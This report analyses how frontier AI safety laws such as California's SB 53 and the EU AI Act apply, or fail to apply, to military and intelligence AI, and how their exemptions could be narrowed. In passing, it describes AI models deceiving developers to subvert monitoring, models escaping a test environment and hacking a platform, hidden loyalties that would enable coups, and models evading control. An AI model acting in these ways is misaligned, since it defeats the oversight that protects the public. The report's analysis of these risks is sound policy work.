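# Proposals to Apply Frontier AI Safety Requirements to Military and National-Security AI

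## Frontier safety requirements and the position of military AI

Frontier safety requirements are legal duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A typical law requires a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, write and follow a safety plan, guard its models against theft, and report serious incidents to a public authority. California and the European Union have such rules in force, and Ziosi (2026) reports in *Trust but Verify* that California's law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. These laws all target commercial developers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use many of the same models, sometimes in altered form and on networks that state regulators cannot access, and the laws mostly do not cover that use. Current proposals to close this gap are largely American, and many are attached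 to the annual defense bill.

### What counts as a frontier model

In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Statutes need a fixed threshold, and legislators have usually based it on computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers a "foundation model" (one with broad training data, general output and many possible tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the developer's later fine-tuning, meaning further training that adjusts a finished model, toward that total. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates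 took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The computing power used to train a model is only a rough proxy for its danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Much of its strength came from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when answering, which a count of training operations largely misses. The paper proposes regulating the company instead, with a trigger such as its yearly spending on AI research. A trigger based on corporate revenue, however, would never cover a military AI model trained by a government agency, whereas a threshold on the model itself could in principle apply regardless of who trained it.

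### The four duties

SB 53 has examples of all four duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. The law's central concept is "catastrophic risk," defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

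The statute requires evaluation indirectly, without prescribing a particular test. A large developer must publish how it sets capability thresholds and how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and it faces a civil penalty if it departs from what it published. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The duty covers behavior as well as capability, because the developer must address the risk that a model it uses internally circumvents oversight. It must send summaries of any assessments of internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

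SB 53 calls the safety plan a "frontier AI framework". It has to cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, mitigations, the use of third-party assessors and internal governance. The company must review the plan at least once a year and publish any material changes, with a justification, within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The first public dispute over compliance came within weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and that the company denied it.

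Security mostly means protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. SB 53 requires the plan to describe the cybersecurity practices that prevent insiders or outsiders from modifying or transferring unreleased weights without authorization. The law sets no minimum standard for these practices, but it holds the company to the ones it chooses.

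Incident reporting has the tightest wording. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorized access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
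- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- a loss of control over the model causes death or bodily injury;
- the model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Three of the four require actual harm. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the event triggered none of California's disclosure rules and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. People are therefore measuring military AI against a fairly light benchmark, built mainly on disclosure.

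### Three ways for a military to hold frontier AI

An armed force can buy access to a commercial model that a company continues to run and update. It can have a company adapt the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on military data, and install it on a classified network. Or it can have its own model, either by training one from scratch or by fine-tuning and running a copy of existing weights without the company. Current US policy allows all three. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and lets them customize or develop systems internally when a commercial product does not fit their security or mission needs.

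Companies still build nearly all frontier AI models. Nguyen and Horowitz, both former officials, comment on the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a large customer of a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate". Training a frontier model from scratch is therefore mostly a future possibility for government agencies. Fine-tuning another developer's model takes far less computing power.

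Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it to the public. The company meets both SB 53 thresholds. The Department of Defense then acquires the same model in each of the three ways.

| Duty in SB 53 | Department buys access | Company adapts the model for a classified network | Department fine-tunes and runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
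| Evaluations | Apply to the commercial model | Apply to a substantially modified version; company may redact the published results | Apply to the original only |
| Safety plan | Applies | Applies, unless a federal contract strictly conflicts with it | No plan for the Department's version |
| Security of weights | Company's plan applies | Company's plan applies to the copies it controls | No duty on the Department |
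| Incident reports | Company reports what it discovers | Company reports, unless secrecy law or the contract prevents it | No duty on the Department |

When the Department buys access to a model, the company's duties under SB 53 stay the same, and the Department takes on none. The Department does not have to test the model for the military task or report incidents to California, and the company's 15-day reporting period begins only when the company itself discovers an incident. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from "catastrophic risk", so mass casualties in a lawful military operation would not count under that heading, although a loss of control that killed someone still would.

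The adapted model is the hardest of the three to classify. The Department is a third party, so supplying it with a substantially modified version seems to count as a deployment that requires a new public report, unless the main purpose of the handover is to develop or evaluate the model. The company may redact whatever national security or federal law requires, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years. If the terms of a federal contract strictly conflict with SB 53, the contract prevails. These exceptions therefore affect public disclosure first, and testing inside the company may well continue. On a natural reading of the definitions, a "frontier developer" must itself have used the threshold amount of computing power, so a defense contractor that lightly fine-tunes another firm's model probably has no obligations under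 SB 53.

Once the Department runs its own copy of a model, almost none of SB 53's duties apply to that copy. The company would have had to publish a report when it handed over the weights, because SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification. The company's tests of the original model remain useful, but fine-tuning can change what a model will do and what it refuses, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to test the fine-tuned version. The Department has no revenue as the statute uses the term, and a state generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress consents. The EU AI Act reaches much the same result more directly, by excluding systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. In the United States, then, duties on a government-held model have to come from Congress or the executive branch.

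### Statute and executive policy

A rule set by statute is harder to undo than one set by presidential memorandum or departmental directive. To repeal a statute, both houses of Congress must pass another one, and the president must sign it or Congress must override the veto. A memorandum or directive binds officials because a superior ordered it, and that superior or a successor can withdraw it without a vote.

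In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the main US policy on how the government should develop and use AI for national security. According to Nguyen, the Biden approach sent frontier models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards body, for voluntary testing. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, prohibited some uses of AI and classed others as high-impact. High-impact uses required minimum practices, such as a risk assessment and testing before use, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive them.

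Neither document is in effect now. NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not mention the framework by name, but "associated guidance" almost certainly refers to it. The memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget until September 3 to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, and set the same deadline for a classified annex. As of early December 2026, no replacement policy appears to be public, though some of the new rules may exist only in classified form.

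In the meantime, the general language of NSPM-11 applies. Agencies must test and evaluate the AI they adopt and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. Readers disagree about how much has changed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a removal of safeguards, whereas Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the policy and mainly doubts whether the administration will carry it out. This disagreement is hard to settle until the replacement policy is public.

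Congress can also leave a policy in the executive's hands but attach a legal duty to it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe how it has done this with Directive 3000.09, the Department's own policy on autonomous weapons. The Department may rewrite the directive but must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of a change. Passing a statute also does not guarantee that the Department will carry it out. Congress ordered the Department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026, and three months after that date Basumallik and colleagues could find no public material showing whether the committee existed.

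### How the yearly defense bill is made

Both of those provisions came from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense programs, which Congress funds through separate appropriations. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft a text and amend it in a session called a markup. Each text then goes to the floor of its chamber, where members can offer further amendments, though in some years the Senate has not finished this step and negotiators have started from its committee's text. Negotiators from the two chambers settle the differences, in a formal conference or informally, and can drop a provision that one or even both chambers approved. The House and Senate then vote on the compromise, and the president signs or vetoes it. Because Congress treats the NDAA as a bill that must pass, members add measures to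 it that might never get a vote alone. The act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists among them an order to write testing standards for publicly available models in classified settings. In July 2026, negotiations over the bill for fiscal year 2027 were under way, and the committee texts covered AI procurement and autonomous weapons, among other subjects.

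## The arguments for and against binding national-security developers

A national-security developer is an agency or contractor that trains or adapts a frontier model for military or intelligence use. Binding these developers would mean giving them some version of the four duties commercial laboratories already have. The rules would not have to copy SB 53, and much of the disagreement is about which of its duties still make sense when the customer is a military or intelligence agency.

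### The case for binding them

The main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The hazards of a frontier model come from its capabilities and dispositions (what it can do and how it tends to behave), not from its customer.
- Versions for military and intelligence use may lack some commercial safeguards, and may have access to more dangerous tools, data and networks.
- Secrecy shuts out journalists, academic researchers and market pressure, which expose many faults in commercial models.
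- An exemption for national security therefore leaves the riskiest deployments with the fewest checks.

Anthropic's Mythos model illustrates the point about capabilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 organizations because it considered the model's offensive cyber capabilities too dangerous for a wider release. According to a source, one of those organizations was the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times story that the NSA uses the model for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers are at the agency to adapt it. A model that can break into a foreign network could do similar damage if it were stolen or if nobody controlled it, even when its legitimate user is an intelligence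 agency.

Some people who worry about military AI do not accept this premise. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that safety belongs to a system in a particular setting, and that nobody can test a model for safety in general. They compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements that vary with its use. On this view the customer matters a great deal, because a model good enough to draft memos may be far too unreliable to pick targets. This seems right, but it hardly supports an exemption. A model with the same weights has the same capabilities in military hands, and military use adds hazards, so a military version would need the general tests and some specific ones as well.

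AI companies loosen safeguards for some government deployments and not for others, but outsiders mostly cannot tell which, because the extent of the changes is only partly public. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that other laboratories have "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national-security work. OpenAI was defending its own contract and named nobody, so this is weak evidence on its own. The company also said that it would supply no "guardrails off" models and would keep full control of its safety systems. Google reportedly accepted looser terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The change described in Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* looks milder,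 since the models "refuse less" when they handle classified information but went through the same safety testing as the company's other models. Analysts need models that will process classified documents, so removing a refusal does not always remove a safeguard.

There is better evidence that military versions get more dangerous access than any ordinary commercial customer gives a chatbot. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that eight firms agreed to put frontier AI on the Department of Defense's classified networks "for lawful operational use". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration about the war with Iran, in which the Department's chief AI officer said that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in the Maven Smart System, the Department's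 main AI-enabled software platform, that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

To reach this conclusion, advocates must also assume, though they do not always say so, that the armed forces' internal checks don't make up for the outside checks lost through an exemption. If military testing were stricter than anything in SB 53, the exemption could be harmless.

### Secret institutions and opaque systems

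Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gives reasons to doubt that internal checks are enough. In her 2025 book, she calls the problem a "double black box". In *The Double Black Box*, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) explain that the outer box is the ordinary secrecy of national-security work. The inner box is the AI system, because even its users may be unable to explain how it gets from input to output.

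Deeks's book, as summarized in Patel (2025), *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, follows the effect through each institution that normally checks the executive in secret. Government lawyers have to judge whether an operation is legal, but they will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn why a weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether AI helped write an intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also have little wish to investigate, since both parties regard AI as the key to competition with China. Deeks gives the example of an autonomous cyber operation that commits an unintended hostile act and starts an armed conflict before Congress knows of it.

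This argument rests mostly on reasoning about how institutions work. Few failures are documented, as one would expect when they are secret. The book records two cases in which public objections led an agency to change its plans, but the public can object only to what it knows about. Companies are not a dependable substitute for public scrutiny. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the company's classified contract, partly because they feared Google could not monitor its AI in a classified environment, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

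Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute for high-risk national-security AI, with reports modeled on those for covert action and notifications modeled on the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into hostilities. Patel, who directs a national-security program at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, supports more reporting but doubts that these models suit AI, because they were designed for separate, identifiable actions. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously, and someone would have to define which of its thousands of outputs count as reportable events.

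### Concentrated power

A different argument applies even to a model that works perfectly. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers to hold buildings and officials to keep ministries running, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently capable AI would remove the need for their cooperation. Political or military leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. The head of an AI project could build in a hidden loyalty that security tests miss and that emerges after deployment. A small group with exclusive access to the best models could also use them for strategy, persuasion and cyberattack until it was strong enough to take over.

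Reliability tests offer no protection when this danger comes from an obedient system, because the system does exactly what its operator wants. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose different remedies: rules on legitimate use, audits for hidden loyalties, access for more than one institution, and purchases from several independent suppliers. An exemption from reliability and paperwork requirements alone might matter little here, but also blocking outside audits would matter a lot.

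The scenario is speculative, since it requires AI that can do most of the work of an army or a government. A model that can refuse unlawful orders could also mistakenly refuse a lawful one, possibly in combat, and whoever writes the refusal rules gains some power over the armed forces. Still, the scenario is why some advocates want duties on government-held models even if they trust the military's engineers completely.

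### Speed against a rival

The Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, argues for speed in a strategy memo of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The Secretary of Defense writes in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do. The memo orders officials to get the newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and tells them to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

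There is a serious case for speed, because a testing rule binds only the country that adopts it. If a safety review took three months and models improved substantially in that time, American forces would enter a crisis with older tools than they could have had, and soldiers might die as a result. Sponsors of safeguards accept much of this argument. Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, warn that slow adoption risks "ceding decisive military advantage" to China and Russia.

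Their answer is that oversight makes lasting adoption possible and is "not a brake on adoption". Egan, Michaels and Withers make nearly the same argument about AI risk management in general in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, noting that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and argue that haste itself weakens a military. Military systems built on commercial models inherit those models' supply chains, so an adversary who poisons the training data or tampers with a model's parameters may compromise the military systems too. Errors also accumulate when one AI tool feeds another in the steps leading to a strike. Early tests of Maven support the general worry. Just Security reports that it identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow.

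Parts of this reply are out of date. In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West wrote that the neural networks behind these models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. Mythos has since reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades, which makes such an absolute claim hard to defend. The Maven figures come from an early version of an image-recognition system and are weak evidence about current frontier models. The supply-chain argument does not depend on models being weak, though, because tampering by an enemy is a worse problem in a more capable model.

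Khlaaf and Myers West also argue from history that rivalry and strict safety limits can coexist. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, American engineers, including Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed formal risk analysis for nuclear technology. But the limits Khlaaf and Myers West cite from Starr were for civilian nuclear power, where a delay of some months did not give the Soviet Union a military advantage.

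Neither side has measured the harm from delay against the harm from failure. The memo gives no estimates to support its ranking of the two, which could be correct for a translation tool and badly wrong for an agent with access to weapons or networks. This matters because one of the memo's projects is to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. Matching the strictness of tests to the stakes would avoid most of the delay for routine tools, but it would still somewhat delay the systems that commanders may want most urgently.

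### Leaks from wider disclosure

A report on what a military model can do, or how it fails, would help an enemy. The more people who read it, the more likely it is to leak, and a central record of failures would attract spies. SB 53's public summaries would be unsuitable for a model that helps plan strikes.

This argument counts against publication more than against the duties themselves. A developer can test a model, write a safety plan and report an incident to people with clearances without telling the public anything. The government has also managed partial disclosure before. Congress required officials to review certain opinions of the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and Patel notes that the public learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programs worked. Even fully classified reporting gives more people access to the information, so some risk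 remains. But withholding information also carries risk, because the armed forces and the public often use models built on the same base, and a flaw that an agency finds and keeps to itself may also be present in the commercial product.

### Testing that already exists

One objection to binding national-security developers is that the Department of Defense had demanding safety standards long before anyone wrote a frontier AI law. Its Directive 3000.09 calls for rigorous verification and testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, a requirement quoted in OpenAI's contract. The best support for this objection comes from Khlaaf and Myers West, who are critics of military AI. They regard frontier laboratories' evaluations as a weak substitute for traditional military testing, because general benchmarks and attempts to provoke harmful answers don't show that a system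 is fit for a specific mission.

One example of a measurable safety standard is the safety integrity level, an engineering scale for how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. The lowest level allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases and the highest in 0.001% to 0.01%. Frontier safety frameworks contain few claims that anyone could check against such numbers. If Congress simply replaced military standards with SB 53, it could make military AI less safe.

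A standard protects nobody if officials set it aside. The strategy memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to be eliminated, and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute. Khlaaf and Myers West report that the Department's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defense, also used general capability evaluations instead of traditional methods. So if the military has good standards, that is at least as strong a reason to write them into law as to leave the Department alone.

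Traditional tests check whether a system does its job reliably under stated conditions. They were not designed for a system that may behave differently when it recognizes a test or may try to get around its controls. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss much of this concern as speculative, but the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment in July 2026 makes that position harder to defend. Tests for such behavior appear to complement traditional ones, and a sensible rule for a military model would require both.

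### Civilian rules and lawful weapons work

Under SB 53, signs of catastrophic risk include expert help with certain weapons, and cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. But armed forces lawfully build weapons, and the NSA lawfully breaks into foreign networks. A rule that treated every such capability as a defect would forbid this work, and a model that refused to discuss explosives would be useless to a bomb-disposal unit.

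Civilian safety tests fit military AI poorly when they measure capabilities, but this is mostly not a problem when they measure dispositions. No commander wants a model that deceives its operators, resists being switched off or hides its mistakes, so tests for these behaviors could carry over with little change. For dangerous capabilities, it makes more sense to examine who can use them, with what authorization and with what protection against theft, than whether the model has them. The law of armed conflict already supplies part of the standard, since it requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants. Someone still has to turn these principles into criteria for passing a test, and Just Security finds that the current Senate bills offer little guidance on what a successful test should demonstrate.

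### The commander in chief

Article II of the US Constitution makes the president commander in chief. On a strong reading, Congress cannot dictate how a commander fights, let alone give an outside reviewer a veto over a weapon in the middle of an operation. There is also a democratic argument, since voters elect the president but not the companies whose usage policies restrict what their models will do. The January memo requires "any lawful use" language in the Department's AI contracts for a narrower reason, which is that companies' usage policies may limit lawful military applications. This issue is central to the Department's dispute with Anthropic.

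Article I gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and to fund them, and Congress has for decades required operational tests of major weapons before full production. A law on what the Defense Department may buy and how it must test its purchases therefore has a fairly strong constitutional basis. A law that limited a commander's choices in battle would be easier to challenge, especially in an emergency. Deeks's notification model would also be more open to challenge than a purchasing law, since presidents have disputed the War Powers Resolution ever since Congress passed it over a veto. The argument from democratic accountability weighs against limits set by companies but supports limits set by an elected legislature. According to Deeks, only the executive branch has so far imposed substantive rules on its own national-security AI.

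### Who tests the government's models

The government asks companies to let it test their models before release, but has announced no similar access to its own models. Voluntary testing was part of the Biden administration's approach, and President Trump set up a new arrangement with Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting others, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order disclaims mandatory licensing. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model's skill with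 biological weapons or tendency to deceive would not by itself bring it into the scheme.

Events soon cast doubt on whether the framework was voluntary. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model and worked with officials to reduce risks. On June 12 the Commerce Department nevertheless imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it cut off everyone's access. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Officials also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. As of late June, the government had published none of the framework's procedures, standards or definitions.

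The order does not provide for anyone outside the government to test a model that an agency has trained or adapted. Companies fill part of this gap when they run the model themselves. OpenAI, for example, says its cloud deployment lets it verify independently that the Department stays within agreed limits. When an agency runs its own copy, public documents show no outside body responsible for testing it, although classified arrangements may exist.

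There are fair reasons for the asymmetry. The order is mainly meant to limit the spread of hacking tools to people who would misuse them, and a model that stays on a classified network does not spread in this way. Agencies also answer to inspectors general, congressional committees and courts in a way that startups do not. These are weaker reasons for having no outside test at all, because theft, hidden flaws and loss of control don't depend on a public release, and Deeks expects AI to make it harder for these same overseers to see what agencies are doing.

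The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It decides which models are dangerous enough for early review, and it is reportedly using one of them for offensive operations. Its motive to learn what a model can do should make it a competent tester, but it also has a motive to keep useful capabilities and flaws to itself. The order already provides for confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure terms when companies entrust their secrets to the government, and similar terms could protect the agency's secrets if cleared outsiders were given access to its own models.

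## Narrowing the military and dual-use exemptions

Civilian AI laws exempt military and intelligence work through a few short clauses, and the wording of each clause determines how much is exempt. The wording matters most for dual-use systems, which serve both civilian and military purposes and include nearly every frontier model.

### What the clauses exempt

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act preserves the member states' powers over national security. It excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems outside the EU market whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so it covers a civilian product that an army uses unchanged. It also applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers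 private contractors as well as ministries.

The exclusion depends on the activity, so the Act can cover a system when police use it but not when the military does. Recital 24, part of the explanatory text that guides courts in reading the Act, explains how this applies to dual-use systems. A company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but a defence ministry's own use of the system is exempt. The ministry's use is also exempt if it repurposes a product sold only to civilians. If someone uses a military system for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily, the system falls under the Act and that user must make sure it complies.

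The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act mentions only AI systems. The Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and a neighboring exclusion for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters could have included models in Article 2(3) too. On a literal reading, a company that puts a frontier model on the EU market keeps all its duties for the model, even if one of its customers is an army. A company that supplied a model only to a defense ministry could argue that it had never put the model on the market, but this argument seems to be untested in court.

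The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(4), "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the convention. The national security exemption in Article 3(2) is optional, so a government may still apply the convention to its intelligence services. A country need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. This condition mostly restates duties that governments already have, and the clause does not assign anyone to check compliance.

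California's SB 53 has no specific exemption for military AI. It excludes lawful federal activity and lets a federal contract prevail, but only to the extent that SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with the contract. The word "strictly" suggests that the company must be unable to obey both, so a contract that does not mention incident reports would not override the requirement to file them. But the Department of Defense helps write the contract, and it could create a conflict by adding a term that forbids the company to tell state officials about events on a classified network. The Department can therefore influence how much is exempt under each contract.

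OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as "harmonized approaches", but that is not enough to conclude that New York copied the federal-contract clause. Any difference may matter less than it seems, because federal courts can set aside a state law that interferes with a federal contract even if the law has no such clause. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a defense of this kind for manufacturers whose military equipment follows precise government specifications.

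### How the European exemption grew

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, added national security to the exclusion.

In 2022, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, supported by seven other civil-society groups, proposed narrower exclusions in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*. The proposal would have limited the military exclusion to "operations having military or defence implications" that military forces carry out under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It rejected a blanket exclusion for national security. Governments could still claim exemptions, but each would have to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and EU law would continue to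 apply to any activity it already covered.

The group's best argument was that a developer cannot know in advance whether a customer will use a system to investigate a drug gang or a bomb threat. Pegasus, spyware that its maker nominally sold for national security, allegedly ended up in ordinary law enforcement and contributed to human rights abuses around the world. The group also asked what "military purposes" meant, for example whether the term covers a peacekeeping force's use of facial recognition. It pointed out that the Act's requirements are mostly basic ones about accuracy, robustness and security, which a security service ought to want anyway.

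The military half of the amendment was flawed because many operations by European armed forces are national or NATO operations, which do not fall under the EU's common policy. Read literally, the amendment would have brought AI for those operations under the Act, which governments were unlikely to accept.

The amendment failed. In December 2022 the Council agreed on a position that excluded military, defense and national-security activities by any type of entity and dropped the word "exclusively". The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's original exclusion, which was for military purposes only. The compromise that became law in 2024 took most of the Council's text but restored "exclusively", so the Act still covers products sold to both markets. The final recital also partly settles the peacekeeping question by bringing military systems back under the rules when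 they are used for humanitarian purposes. The civil-society groups still lost almost completely on national security.

### Limits on what the EU and US states can regulate

The governments based their main legal argument on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU's Court of Justice has read this article more narrowly than many governments would like. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the bulk retention of phone and internet data, it held that a national-security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law relied heavily on this passage.

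But the judgment gives less support for regulating government-held models. EU law applied because governments were imposing duties on private telecom companies. The Court added that when a state intercepts communications itself, without placing duties on the companies, the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications does not apply and national law mostly governs. By analogy, the EU can probably regulate a company that sells a model to a defense ministry. It already has a directive on how governments buy defense equipment, with an exception for essential security interests. The EU has a much weaker claim to regulate a model that an intelligence agency fine-tunes and runs itself.

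The judgment also does not require EU lawmakers to legislate as far as the treaty allows. Article 2(3) excludes private contractors as well as the state, though the EU could probably have regulated the contractors.

American states face a firmer barrier, because the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution bars them from regulating federal operations. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) to a post-office driver whom Maryland had convicted for driving without a state license. It did so again in *Hancock v. Train* (1976), when Kentucky wanted to require federal facilities to get state air-pollution permits. A California rule that required the NSA to test its own models would fail for the same reason.

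States have more freedom to regulate contractors, as long as they treat them like other companies. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a workers' compensation law that singled out people who worked for contractors at a federal nuclear site. A state law that covers all frontier developers can therefore bind a company that also sells to the Pentagon, within the limits of federal contracts and secrecy law. Courts would probably strike down a law aimed only at suppliers of military AI.

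### Four ways to narrow an exemption

Suppose a European company trains a general-purpose model large enough to fall under the EU's strictest duties. It sells the model to a hospital, which uses it to sort emergency patients by urgency. It then licenses the model to a defense ministry to plan supplies. The ministry passes a copy of the weights to an intelligence agency, which fine-tunes the model to find suspects in intercepted messages. Lawmakers who wanted to narrow the exemption could draft it in four ways.

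| Drafting technique | Hospital | Defense ministry | Intelligence agency's fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the exemption | Covered | Covered | Covered on paper, with few clear duties and a likely challenge under Article 4(2) |
| Exempt only exclusively military or security uses | Covered | Company's duties continue; ministry's own use exempt | Exempt |
| Attach duties to the model, whoever the customer is | Covered | Covered | Original model covered; new version covered only if the law makes someone responsible for it |
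| Cover everything, with recorded exceptions | Covered | Covered unless an official records an exception | Covered unless an official records an exception |

Another option is to delete the exemption entirely, which the European Center's amendment came close to doing for national security. Deletion would stop a government from reviving a banned practice under a security label, which the group feared would happen with live facial recognition in public places. It would have less effect on an intelligence agency's own copy of a model. Article 4(2) would still stand, so courts would have to settle how far the Act reached. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation. An agency that adapts a model to read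 intercepts would use far less, so it would normally avoid those duties. Someone would still have to write duties that fit intelligence work.

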